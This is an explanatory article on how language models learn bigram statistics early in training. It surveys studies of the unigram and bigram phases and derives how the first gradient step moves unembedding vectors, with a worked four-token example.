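# Bigram Statistics as the First Signal Language Models Learn, and How Unembedding Vectors Encode Them

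## What are bigram statistics, and where can a language model store them?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Nearly all the very large models behind chatbots and coding assistants are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer starts with random weights, and training corrects them slightly after each batch of predictions on an enormous amount of text. Bigram statistics are among the first things it learns. They measure how often one piece of text directly follows another, such as "the" after "of" or "Obama" after "Barack". They are crude, and linguists and engineers counted them long before anyone trained a neural network on text. Because they fit in a plain table, they are one of the few cases where a person can work out on paper what a network should learn first and then check the weights.

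### Tokens and their frequencies

The items are tokens, which are not quite words. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary, whose size is V. The GPT models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose tokeniser researchers still use for small experiments, V is 50,257. A common word usually becomes one token that includes its leading space (" the"), while a rare word is split into several. Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, find that this merging absorbs a good deal of the short-range regularity in text. For example, the model no longer has to learn that "h" often follows "t", because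 "th" mostly sits inside longer tokens. Token bigram statistics describe the regularity that remains between adjacent tokens, which is still substantial.

Two distributions matter from here on. The unigram distribution P(b) is the share of all tokens in the corpus that are token b, regardless of context. The bigram distribution P(b|a) is the share of the occurrences of token a that have b directly after them:

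P(b|a) = count(a followed by b) / count(a)

Throughout, a is the current token, or predecessor, and b is a candidate for the next token, or successor. Averaging P(b|a) over all predecessors, weighted by their frequencies P(a), gives P(b).

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through a bigram table built from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to an old dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley. "Want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so P(to|want) is 0.66. "Food" follows "chinese" with probability 0.52. Most cells of the table are zero. The table combines regularities from different sources without distinguishing them. Verbs tend to follow "to" because of grammar, while many sentences begin with "I" because of what people use such a system for. Users also wanted Chinese food more often than English food, which the textbook calls a cultural fact.

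Jurafsky and Martin generated random sentences from the unigram and bigram frequencies in Shakespeare. The unigram frequencies produced "Hill he late speaks; or! a more to leg less first you enter", and the bigram frequencies produced "What means, sir. I confess she? then all sorts, he is trim, captain." The bigram sample is still nonsense, but most of its neighbouring word pairs are plausible.

Token frequencies are extremely uneven. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most frequent word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so the tenth word is about a tenth as common as the first. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) found that this holds approximately on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, both for overall frequencies and for the words that follow a given word, ranked from most to least likely.

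The 1/k approximation fits the most common tokens only loosely. In FineWeb, another large web corpus, split by GPT-2's tokeniser, the full stop makes up 3.8% of all tokens, the comma 3.6%, " the" 3.4% and the line break 2.2%. An exact 1/k law over 50,257 tokens would give the most common token nearly 9%. Even so, " the" is about 1,700 times as common as the average vocabulary entry, and about one prediction in thirty is of the token after " the".

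### Softmax, loss and gradient descent

For each position in a text, the network produces V raw scores called logits, one per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total: p(b) = exp(z_b) / Σ_c exp(z_c), where z_b is the logit of token b and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Raising b's logit by 1 relative to another token's multiplies the ratio of b's probability to that token's by e, about 2.72. If all logits are equal, every token gets probability 1/V, and an untrained network typically starts close to that.

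Cross-entropy loss measures how bad a prediction was. At one position it is −log p(b), where b is the token that actually came next, and the loss on a text is the average over its positions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 nats, and if it gives it one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9. Exponentiating the average loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. If the next token follows a distribution P, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy of P, −Σ P(b) log P(b), and only a prediction equal to P reaches it. The average loss of any other prediction exceeds the entropy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P.

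Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, L is the loss on the current batch of text, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Each weight therefore moves in proportion to its effect on the loss. Most practical training uses refinements that rescale these steps, the best known of which is Adam.

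### One token's path through a transformer

At the position of " the" in the text "sat on the", a language model has to predict what comes next. The account below follows *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

The model first looks up " the" in its embedding matrix, which holds one vector e_a for each token a. Each vector has d entries, where d is the model's width (768 in the smallest GPT-2). (GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's position in the text, which we can ignore here.) The embedding e_a is the starting value of a running sum at that position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it.

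The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions. It scores how well each one matches the current position, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds a weighted mixture of vectors computed from those positions. No other part of the network moves information between positions, so this is the only way the model can use "sat on" at this point. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward) layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Normalisation steps between layers keep the numbers in a workable range. Large models have up to about a hundred of these attention–MLP pairs.

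What the stream contains after the last layer is the hidden state h. The output layer then holds a second vector for each token, the unembedding vector u_b, and the logit of b is the dot product u_b · h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. The logit is large when u_b and h point in similar directions. Since h is a sum, the logit splits into a sum too, if one ignores the final normalisation:

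u_b · h = u_b · e_a + u_b · (everything the layers added)

The first term is the direct path, the route from embedding to output that goes through no layer at all.

### The zero-layer transformer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a transformer with every layer removed. Only the direct path is left, so the logit of b after a is u_b · e_a. These logits form a V-by-V table, the product of the unembedding and embedding matrices.

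Such a model gives the same prediction after "sat on the" as after "who ate the", because nothing except the current token enters the calculation. The best it can do follows from the floor on the loss. Group all positions in the corpus by their current token. Within the group for a, the next tokens are distributed as P(b|a), and the model has one fixed prediction for the whole group, so the group's loss is lowest when that prediction equals P(b|a). In terms of logits this means

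u_b · e_a = log P(b|a) + c_a

where c_a can be any number that does not depend on b, since the softmax ignores it. The ideal zero-layer transformer is a bigram table in logarithmic form. In the restaurant corpus, "want" has "to" after it 608 times and "chinese" 6 times, so the dot product of e_want with u_to would have to exceed its dot product with u_chinese by log(608/6), or about 4.6. For pairs that never occur the target is the logarithm of zero, minus infinity. Training can only push those logits further and further down.

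A real model would also fall short of the ideal because its embedding and unembedding matrices are too small to store the whole table. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the table has about 2.5 billion cells, while the two matrices, at width 768, contain 77 million numbers in total. Most of the cells are empty, but the filled ones still outnumber the numbers in the matrices. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) counted about 130 million distinct token pairs in a sample of FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. Elhage and colleagues accordingly write of approximating the bigram log-likelihoods.

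When the layers are added back, the direct path remains, but the layers can store bigram statistics too. An MLP layer can compute what tends to follow a because its input contains e_a, and an attention layer can do something similar by attending from a position to itself. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect the direct path of a larger model to hold the bigrams that more general rules in the layers do not cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

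*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) supports this with measurements on trained networks. Keeping only the embeddings, unembeddings and normalisation parameters did not reproduce bigram predictions; some weights inside the layers were also necessary. But the trained embeddings carried much of the information. A network with trained embeddings and random layer weights contained a subnetwork that predicted bigrams well, while none was found in a fully random network. So in a trained model the bigram table is spread over several parts, and one cannot read it off the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices.

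### How much loss each kind of knowledge saves

Each of these simple predictors has a characteristic loss that can be compared with a model's training curve. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of log 50,257, or 10.8 nats, on any text. Predicting the unigram distribution at every position gives a loss equal to that distribution's entropy, which is about 7.66 nats for FineWeb.

The bigram level is harder to estimate. The best available figure for this tokeniser is 5.40 nats, from Barkeshli and colleagues. They built a bigram model of FineWeb-Edu, generated artificial text from it, trained small transformers of many sizes on that text, and estimated the loss at which the results would level off. To keep the computation manageable, they first dropped every pair that occurred five times or fewer, which left 33 million pairs. The dropped pairs can account for at most about 5%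 of a corpus of ten billion tokens, but they are the surprising ones, so the bigram entropy of the full text is probably somewhat higher than 5.40 nats. The same method applied to the real text gives 3.18 nats.

| What the predictor uses | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform guess) | 10.8 | 50,257 | any |
| Token frequencies (unigram) | 7.66 | about 2,100 | FineWeb |
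| The current token (bigram) | about 5.4 | about 220 | FineWeb-Edu, rare pairs removed |
| Up to 100 tokens of context, small transformers (fitted limit) | about 3.2 | about 24 | FineWeb-Edu |

The rows come from two related corpora, so the differences between them are only approximate. By these figures, knowing the current token saves about 2.3 nats more than knowing the frequencies alone. Other data give savings of the same order. On *Wall Street Journal* text, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a unigram model and 170 for a bigram model, a saving of 1.7 nats per word. A trigram model, which also uses the word before that, has a perplexity of 109 and saves only another 0.4 nats. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that transformers early in training came close first to unigram and then to bigram probabilities. It reports an average KL divergence of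 3.86 between the two distributions, apparently in bits, which would be 2.7 nats.

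## Do language models really learn bigrams first?

Not quite. A model's predictions come closest to plain token frequencies first, and closest to the bigram table only after that. All four of the studies below that measured both found this order. Bigrams are the first thing a model learns about context. (Frequencies get a head start because one adjustment, identical at every position, is enough to capture them, whereas bigrams need a different adjustment for each predecessor.)

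The evidence is behavioural. During training, researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and compare each copy's predictions with those of n-gram tables. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram table predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it. Unigrams and bigrams are the cases n = 1 and n = 2.

### Early measurements

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen trained four networks from scratch on books and Wikipedia articles. Two were transformers: one of the GPT-2 type, and BERT, which fills in a hidden token using the text on both sides of it. The other two were LSTMs, an older design that reads tokens one at a time and carries a memory forward. One LSTM read left to right and the other read in both directions. Chang and Bergen saved about 200 checkpoints of each network, most from early in training.

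To compare the networks with children, they first tracked 611 words from a standard inventory of children's vocabulary. For each word, they plotted the surprisal during training, which is −log₂ of the probability that the network gave the word where it occurred. The curves started at about 14.9 bits, the value for random guessing over a vocabulary of 30,000, and many then moved towards the value that the word's overall frequency would give. This happened even where it made the prediction worse. For example, "lollipop" is so rare that its frequency gives it a lower probability than random guessing would, and the LSTM's probability for it fell accordingly in sentences where "lollipop" was the correct word.

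The lollipop curve is stronger evidence than a dip in the distance to the frequency distribution. A network that moved straight from random guessing to its final, context-sensitive predictions would also show that dip, because good predictions favour common words and the network would pass fairly near the frequency distribution on the way. But the probability it gave "lollipop" in sentences containing the word would rise from the start. The measured probability fell first, so the network did move towards the frequency distribution before moving towards its final predictions.

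Chang and Bergen then compared whole distributions. At each checkpoint, they computed the average KL divergence between the network's predictions and each of the unigram and bigram distributions on 16,000 held-out sequences. In all four networks, the divergence for unigrams fell to a minimum and then rose, and the divergence for bigrams did the same somewhat later. The unigram dip was most pronounced in the LSTMs.

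The bigram distance also fell during the unigram phase, because a network that predicts pure frequencies is closer to the bigram table than a random guesser is. This first fall took the left-to-right networks roughly to the 3.86 bits that separate the unigram and bigram tables, so learning the frequencies can explain nearly all of it. Only the later fall is evidence of bigram learning, because it continued after the networks had started to move away from the frequencies.

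### What "overfitting to bigrams" means

Chang and Bergen describe the networks as having temporarily "overfitted" to unigrams and then to bigrams, and later papers have kept the word. Here it means only that the predictions are closer to the bigram table at one point in training than they are later. The word is slightly confusing because overfitting usually means that a model has memorised its training data and does worse on new text, while the loss on new text keeps falling throughout training in these networks.

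A good model's predictions have to differ from the bigram table's, which are the same after "sat on the" and "who ate the" because both end in "the". As the model learns to use the earlier words, its predictions for the two phrases move away from each other and from the table's.

If a model's predictions match the true probabilities given the whole context, their average KL divergence from the bigram table equals the reduction in loss from the extra context. Using the rough figures given earlier, 5.4 nats for bigrams and 3.2 nats for up to 100 tokens of context, this is about 2.2 nats. Chang and Bergen measured the divergence in the opposite direction, where the equality does not hold, but that divergence is also zero only when the predictions equal the table. So a late rise in the distance does not mean that anything has gone wrong, and the weights may still encode the bigram table.

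### Five runs of GPT-2

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 five times, with different random starting weights and a different order of the training text each time. They recorded the surprisal of a million held-out tokens at 222 checkpoints and correlated these with the surprisals from n-gram tables up to n = 5. The correlation with unigrams was highest around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens of training. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams peaked later, in that order.

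The models also generated text at a low sampling temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens produced were "the", a comma or a full stop, and one model continued "This is" with a long string of commas. At step 1,000, the same prompt produced "a few of the first of the same of the world's", and 86.5% of all completions contained "of the first".

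This doesn't quite fit a neat sequence of phases. The correlation with unigrams peaks at roughly step 1,000, yet a pure frequency model would produce the same few tokens in any order instead of settling on "of the first". Evidently the models had already learned a good deal about what follows "of" and "the" while their surprisals, averaged over a million tokens, still looked most like unigram frequencies. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) calls this period the "unigram-output stage" and describes its predictions as mostly independent of context. The word "mostly" is needed because the models start learning bigrams before the unigram correlation peaks.

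The five runs also resembled one another most at almost exactly the point where they matched the unigram distribution. They then slowly diverged until they neared the 5-gram table, and converged again later. A corpus has only one set of word frequencies, so it makes sense that independent runs agree most when they match those frequencies.

### Artificial text and the bigram score

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated text from a table and measured how well models predicted it, rather than comparing the models' predictions on real text with the table. They tested the Pythia transformers, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and whose checkpoints the research group EleutherAI has published. They counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and sampled sequences of about 2,000 tokens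 from each table. In the bigram text, only the current token helps to predict the next one, so a model that relies on grammar or topic will predict it poorly.

The loss on both kinds of text dropped to a trough between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. The unigram trough always came before the bigram trough. It was also shallower, but that means little because unigram text is harder to predict. The lowest possible loss is 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text. Different random seeds hardly changed the curves, and a much longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate gradually increases, had no consistent effect on their shape. The loss on text from 3-gram and 4-gram tables had no trough, though the 3-gram loss levelled off for a while at about the same point.

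After step 1,000, the loss on the artificial text fell again, most clearly in the larger models. This was probably because the models could by then learn the statistics of an unusual text as they processed it, not because they had returned to predicting from bigrams. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss declined from the beginning of a sequence to its end, which fits this explanation. A low loss on bigram text is therefore a sign of a bigram phase only early in training.

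None of the results so far tells us how close a model gets to the bigram table in absolute terms. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, measured that with what they call the bigram score. At a position where the current token is a, it is

−Σ_b P(b|a) log p(b)

where P(b|a) comes from counts in the training data and p(b) is the model's prediction. They averaged this over 5,000 fixed positions. This is a cross-entropy, so its excess over the entropy of the table is the KL divergence.

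They trained a very small transformer, with two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters, on part of the Pile. Its bigram score was lowest around step 900, when it was only 0.3 nats above the entropy. A model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency is unlikely to come so close. In Chang and Bergen's data, the unigram distribution was 2.7 nats from the bigram table, which is nine times as far. The two experiments used different vocabularies, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. A version with one attention layer reached its minimum at the same step.

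A second test supports this. Hoogland and colleagues deleted the model's information about token positions and measured the loss again. The deletion had almost no effect on the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards. A model that does not know the order of the earlier tokens cannot use trigrams, though it could still use information about which tokens have occurred.

Hoogland and colleagues did not measure the distance to the unigram distribution, so their experiment does not show whether the model learned unigram or bigram statistics first. They also used a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, which breaks many ordinary words into pieces. Some of the bigrams that improved most were parts of a single word, such as "ab" followed by "out". With fewer token types, each pair is more frequent, and they suspect that this made the bigram stage stand out more than it would with a normal vocabulary.

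### Transformers, Mamba and RWKV

A more recent comparison, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), is by far the largest, with 1,418 checkpoints. Many came from existing models: Pythia in ten sizes, with ten random seeds for each of the five smallest, and GPT-2 in two sizes, with four seeds each. They also trained 18 models, six each of the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses all preceding tokens into a fixed-size state that it updates with each new token. RWKV is a modern recurrent network. Neither uses the attention layers of a transformer.

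All 18 models had between 130 and 169 million parameters and shared a tokeniser. Models with the same seed also read the same text in the same order for 4,000 steps, which is about 2 billion tokens. So any difference between the curves would have to come from the design or the training settings that go with it.

Michaelov and colleagues took 77,999 English sentences from the web and picked one word from each, always the fifth or later. The word had to be a single token for every model, and the passage could not occur in the training data, so that no model could have memorised it. At every checkpoint, they recorded the log-probability the model gave each word. Across all the words, they correlated these values with the log-probabilities from unigram to 5-gram tables counted on the model's training corpus.

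In every model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then bigrams, then trigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with a longer n-gram rose, the correlations with shorter ones fell. Larger models moved further away from the short n-grams than smaller ones did. Different seeds of the same model gave nearly identical curves.

From step 80 onwards, the predictions of their own 18 models correlated at 0.93 or more at every checkpoint, including between a transformer and a Mamba or RWKV model. The agreement at step 80 is perhaps unsurprising, since models that have learned little except word frequencies will make similar predictions. But it lasted until training ended at step 4,000, after the correlation with unigrams had begun to fall.

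In their second experiment, they used a linear regression to measure how much of a model's behaviour these simple statistics explain together. The regression predicts the model's log-probability for a word from its unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. Early in training, the unigram weight rose steeply from about zero, while the 5-gram weight went slightly negative. When the unigram weight peaked, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. After that, the unigram weight fell, the 5-gram weight rose, and both gradually settled. The results were similar whether the n-gram counts came from the model's own training corpus or another one, so the models apparently learned general properties of English text rather than quirks of one corpus.

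Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next token may shape these phases more than any particular architecture does. The earlier results on LSTMs fit that, and so do the results on BERT. Chang and Bergen remarked that a transformer has no architectural reason to favour adjacent tokens. This is not quite right for GPT-2, because the direct path favours the current token, but it holds for BERT. At a masked position, BERT's residual stream starts with a mask token, and information about the neighbours has to arrive through attention. BERT still went through a bigram phase (with a table that used both neighbours), so the direct path cannot be the whole explanation.

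These networks share more than the task, though. They all begin with a vector for each token and end with an output layer and a softmax. So when a transformer and Mamba behave alike, we can't tell how much is due to the task and how much to these shared components.

### When the peaks fall

| Study | Model | Tokens per step | Closest to unigrams | Closest to bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124M parameters | 33,000 | about step 1,000 (33M tokens) | after step 1,000 |
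| Belrose and colleagues | Pythia, 14M to 12B | 2 million | between steps 64 and 256 (130M to 500M tokens) | same interval, but later |
| Hoogland and colleagues | two attention layers, 3M | 102,000 | not measured | about step 900 (92M tokens) |

Michaelov and colleagues plot their peaks without listing the steps, but their regressions roughly indicate the timing. In all the models trained on OpenWebText, the three quantities explained at least half the variance from step 40 (20 million tokens) onwards. In most Pythia models they did so from step 64 (about 130 million tokens), and in the two smallest from step 128 or 256. The Pythia peaks are hard to date more precisely because the early checkpoints are at steps 64, 128, 256 and 512, so a peak that appears at step 128 could be anywhere between 64 and 256.

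Models don't all learn bigrams at the same training step or after the same number of tokens. Michaelov and colleagues' OpenWebText models were trained on a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia but generally entered each phase in fewer steps. Larger Pythia models tended to enter the phases earlier, while the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes entered them later. Optimiser settings probably matter too. In Chang and colleagues' runs, the learning rate did not reach its full value until step 10,000, so the first thousand updates were small, which may be why their unigram peak came so late when counted in steps.

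In all cases this happens very early. Step 256 is less than 0.2% of the way through Pythia's training, and step 900 is less than 2% of the way through training for Hoogland and colleagues' small model.

### How far to trust the curves

Unigram and bigram probabilities are correlated, since a common word tends to be likely after most other words. Even for 5-grams, the correlation with unigram log-probabilities is 0.63 in Chang and colleagues' data, so a model that had learned only word frequencies would already show that correlation with the 5-gram table. A rising bigram curve is therefore weak evidence of bigram learning while the unigram curve is also rising. It becomes informative when the unigram curve turns down and the bigram curve keeps rising, as the studies that tracked both found.

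The regression by Michaelov and colleagues separates the overlapping influences more cleanly, but it pairs unigrams with 5-grams, and they did not repeat it with bigrams. Also, when a five-word sequence did not appear in the corpus, they used the count for a shorter one with a penalty, so some of the growing "5-gram" weight comes from trigrams and bigrams.

The studies also differ in what they count. Michaelov and colleagues counted word bigrams, because their models had different tokenisers, while the other studies counted token bigrams. Every word they tested was a single token, but the word before it could be several. If the tokeniser splits that earlier word into three tokens, a word bigram includes all three, while a token bigram includes only the last. A model therefore sometimes has to look back several tokens to match their word bigrams, so their bigram peak might come a little later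 than a token-level one would. They expect that this would not change the overall pattern, which seems reasonable because the token-level studies found the same order.

The choice of measure probably matters more, because correlation ignores scale. If a model's log-probabilities are exactly half the unigram log-probabilities plus a constant, their correlation with the unigram table is 1. But a token that is 400 times as common as another is only 20 times as likely under this model, so the predictions are much too flat and the KL divergence is substantial. A model at the very start of training could easily be in this condition, with logits that point in the right direction but are still too small. The correlation would then peak before the divergence reached its minimum.

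The two measures also weight tokens differently. KL divergence compares the entire distribution at each position and gives most weight to the tokens that are likely according to the table. The correlations use only the word that actually came next, and count a rare word as much as a common one. The two measures therefore need not agree on the step at which a model is closest to bigrams, and the figures in the table above are not strictly comparable. But the unigram peak comes before the bigram peak by correlation, by KL divergence and by the loss on artificial text.

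## What does the first training step do to each unembedding vector?

The first training step moves each token's unembedding vector towards the embeddings of the tokens that usually come just before that token. If the output layer starts at zero, this step changes only the unembedding vectors. Both results follow from a short calculus derivation that depends very little on the network's internal architecture, which may partly explain why transformers, Mamba and RWKV all came to match the bigram table so early.

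### The update from a single prediction

Suppose the hidden state at some position is h, and the token that actually comes next is t. The loss there is −log p(t), with a small p for the model's probabilities and a capital P for frequencies in the corpus. Written out with the softmax, the loss is

L = −z_t + log Σ_c exp(z_c)

If the logit z_b rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate p(b). If b happens to be t, the first term also falls at the rate 1. So the loss changes with z_b at the rate p(b) − 1[b = t], where 1[b = t] is 1 when b is the token that came next and 0 otherwise. Since z_b = u_b · h, the gradient for the vector u_b is this rate times h, and a step of gradient descent gives

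change in u_b = η(1[b = t] − p(b)) h

The unembedding vector of the token that came next moves in the direction of h. Every other token's vector moves in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave that token.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive the same formula and use it to correct a common explanation. In trained models the token vectors tend to sit together in a small region away from the origin. Earlier work blamed the push along −h, which all the wrong tokens have in common, and named it the "common enemy effect". But the pushes add up to 1 − p(t), which is exactly the size of the pull on the right token. Summed over the vocabulary, the updates cancel, so under plain gradient descent the average of all the unembedding vectors never moves. (Under Adam it can, because Adam rescales the updates of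 different tokens differently.)

With GPT-2's vocabulary and a uniform prediction, the unembedding vector of the correct token moves by 0.99998 ηh, and the vector of each of the other 50,256 tokens moves by about −0.00002 ηh.

The formula is exact throughout training for any network that ends in unembedding vectors and a softmax. *Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) states it for an arbitrary function between the embeddings and the output layer. The first step is special only because p(b) and h are both simple then.

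### Why p(b) and h are simple at the start

If every unembedding vector starts at zero, every logit is zero and p(b) is exactly 1/V. Starting at zero is an established practice, and *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which is about transferring training settings from small models to large ones, has a section of practical advice on it. Small random values are more common. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) describes the GPT convention, which draws every weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02.

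The final normalisation step gives h a length of roughly √d, or 27.7 in the smallest GPT-2, so the starting logits have a standard deviation of about 0.02 × 27.7, or 0.55. Most tokens therefore start with a probability within a factor of two of the uniform value, 1/V. This difference hardly affects the first update, because the pull on the right token is 1 − p(b), which is almost 1 either way.

The hidden state is equally simple if the layers add nothing to the residual stream, because h is then e_a, ignoring the change in length from normalisation. *NeoMME* (2026), a model that processes images as well as text, sets the last matrix of each attention and MLP layer to zero, so that each layer initially passes its input through unchanged. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* compared this choice with random initialisation and got a lower loss with the zeros. If the layers start with small random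 weights instead, h is e_a plus whatever they add, and the formula for u_b holds with that h.

A zero output layer also blocks all other learning on the first step. The rest of the network affects the loss only through h. If h changes slightly, the logit of b changes in proportion to u_b, so the gradient for h is

Σ_b (p(b) − 1[b = t]) u_b

and this is zero when all the u_b are zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of every weight further back contains this sum as a factor. So none of them moves.

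*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) proves this for attention-only transformers whose weights all start at zero. After one step, only the output matrix differs from zero. The value matrices, which determine what an attention layer adds to the stream, start to change on the second step because their gradient contains the output matrix. The weights that determine how much attention each earlier position gets start to change on the third, because their gradient also contains the value matrices. With a small random output matrix, the other weights also change on the first step, but their gradients are proportional to the small values in that matrix.

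### Averaging over the corpus

A training step averages the update over many positions. Group the positions by their current token, as for the zero-layer transformer. The group of a holds a share P(a) of them, and the average of 1[b = t] within it is P(b|a), so the whole update is

change in u_b = η Σ_a P(a)(P(b|a) − 1/V) e_a

The coefficients form a table with one row for each predecessor and one column for each successor, the centred bigram matrix B:

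B_ab = P(a)(P(b|a) − 1/V)

The product P(a)P(b|a) is a joint probability, the share of adjacent pairs in the corpus that consist of a followed by b. Subtracting P(a)/V from it makes each row of B sum to zero.

The step pulls u_b towards the embedding of a if b follows a more often than one time in V, and pushes it away otherwise. With V = 50,257, the step pulls the vector of almost any token that has ever followed a, but most of the vocabulary has never followed a and is pushed away. The pull can be much larger than the push. For example, " the" makes up 3.4% of all tokens, so a word that follows it one time in a hundred gets a coefficient of 0.00034 for e_the. A word that never follows " the" gets −0.0000007, which is about 500 times smaller in magnitude.

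Yao and Xu group the terms by successor, which gives another useful way to read the formula. Since P(a)P(b|a) equals P(b)P(a|b), where P(a|b) is the share of b's occurrences that have a just before them, the update is

η [P(b) × (average embedding of b's predecessors) − (1/V) × (average embedding over the corpus)]

The first term is multiplied by the token's frequency, so if two tokens follow the same predecessors but one occurs a tenth as often, its first term is a tenth as large. The second term is the same for every token.

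In real text, the large entries of B correspond to word pairs one would expect. Im and colleagues computed B for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. The highest-valued successors of "red" include "ball", "car", "dress" and "truck". Those of "to" include "play", "go" and "help", and those of "the" include "park", "little" and "bird".

In practice, the frequencies come from one batch, not the whole corpus. A token with a frequency of one in 100,000 appears about 20 times in a Pythia batch of 2 million tokens. It is usually absent from the 33,000-token batches that Chang and colleagues used for GPT-2, and when it is absent, the first step adds no information to the unembedding vectors about which tokens follow it.

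### A language with four tokens

Suppose a language has only four tokens, "the", "cat", "dog" and "ran". "Cat" and "dog" follow "the" equally often, "ran" always follows either of them, and "the" always follows "ran". The text reads like "the dog ran the cat ran the cat ran". Over a long text, the frequencies are 1/3 each for "the" and "ran", and 1/6 each for "cat" and "dog".

Suppose the four embeddings are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Then u_b · e_a is exactly the coefficient of e_a in u_b. Starting from zero, one step with learning rate η makes the logits equal to ηB. With η = 12 they are:

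| Current token | the | cat | dog | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| cat | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| dog | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| ran | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For example, "cat" follows "the" with probability 1/2, so the entry is 12 × 1/3 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1. Applying the softmax to the first row gives P(cat|the) = e/(2e + 2/e) = 0.44, compared with 0.5 in the corpus. The model gives "ran" a probability of 0.71 after "cat", and "the" a probability of 0.95 after "ran". The average loss falls from log 4 = 1.386 to about 0.405.

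A learning rate of 12 is far higher than those used in real training. It has to be large here because the entries of B are small (the largest is 1/4) and the embeddings are short. In a real model, h has a length of about √d, which multiplies all these logits by d, just as a larger η would.

The columns of the table are the unembedding vectors, and the columns for "cat" and "dog" are identical. The two words never occur next to each other in this language, but they get the same update because they follow the same token equally often. As long as the embeddings stay fixed, further training of the output layer will not separate them.

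The rows for "cat" and "ran" differ in a less sensible way. Each token has only one possible successor, so the next token is equally certain after both. But the correct successor leads the others by 4 after "ran" and by 2 after "cat", only because "ran" is twice as common. When a token a has only one possible successor, the lead after one step is exactly ηP(a).

In this language, a model that used only the token frequencies could not get its loss below the unigram entropy, 1.330, and a perfect bigram model would reach the bigram entropy, 0.231. The single step takes the loss below the first figure and most of the way to the second. Real models come close to the unigram distribution on the way to the bigram distribution, so the example leaves out an important stage of their training.

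### Where the first step points and where training ends

After the first step, the logits are proportional to the centred joint probabilities in B, whereas the logits of an ideal bigram model are log P(b|a) plus a constant for each a. These are different tables, although people describe both as "the bigram statistics".

One can see how training gets from the first to the second by writing down the later updates. If only the output layer learns and h stays equal to e_a, each step has the same form as before, with the model's current prediction p(b|a) in place of 1/V:

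change in u_b = η Σ_a P(a)(P(b|a) − p(b|a)) e_a

With independent embeddings this is zero only when the predictions match the bigram table. The frequency P(a) affects how fast the predictions after a improve but has no influence on where they end up. In the four-token language, a second step with η = 12 already makes up some of the ground that "cat" lost to "ran":

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Bigram table |
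|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" after "the" | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| "ran" after "cat" | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1 |
| "the" after "ran" | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Average loss (nats) | 1.386 | 0.405 | 0.329 | 0.231 |

Training approaches the values in the last column but never reaches them. After 1,000 steps, the probability of "ran" following "cat" would be about 0.9996, and its lead over the other tokens would still be growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

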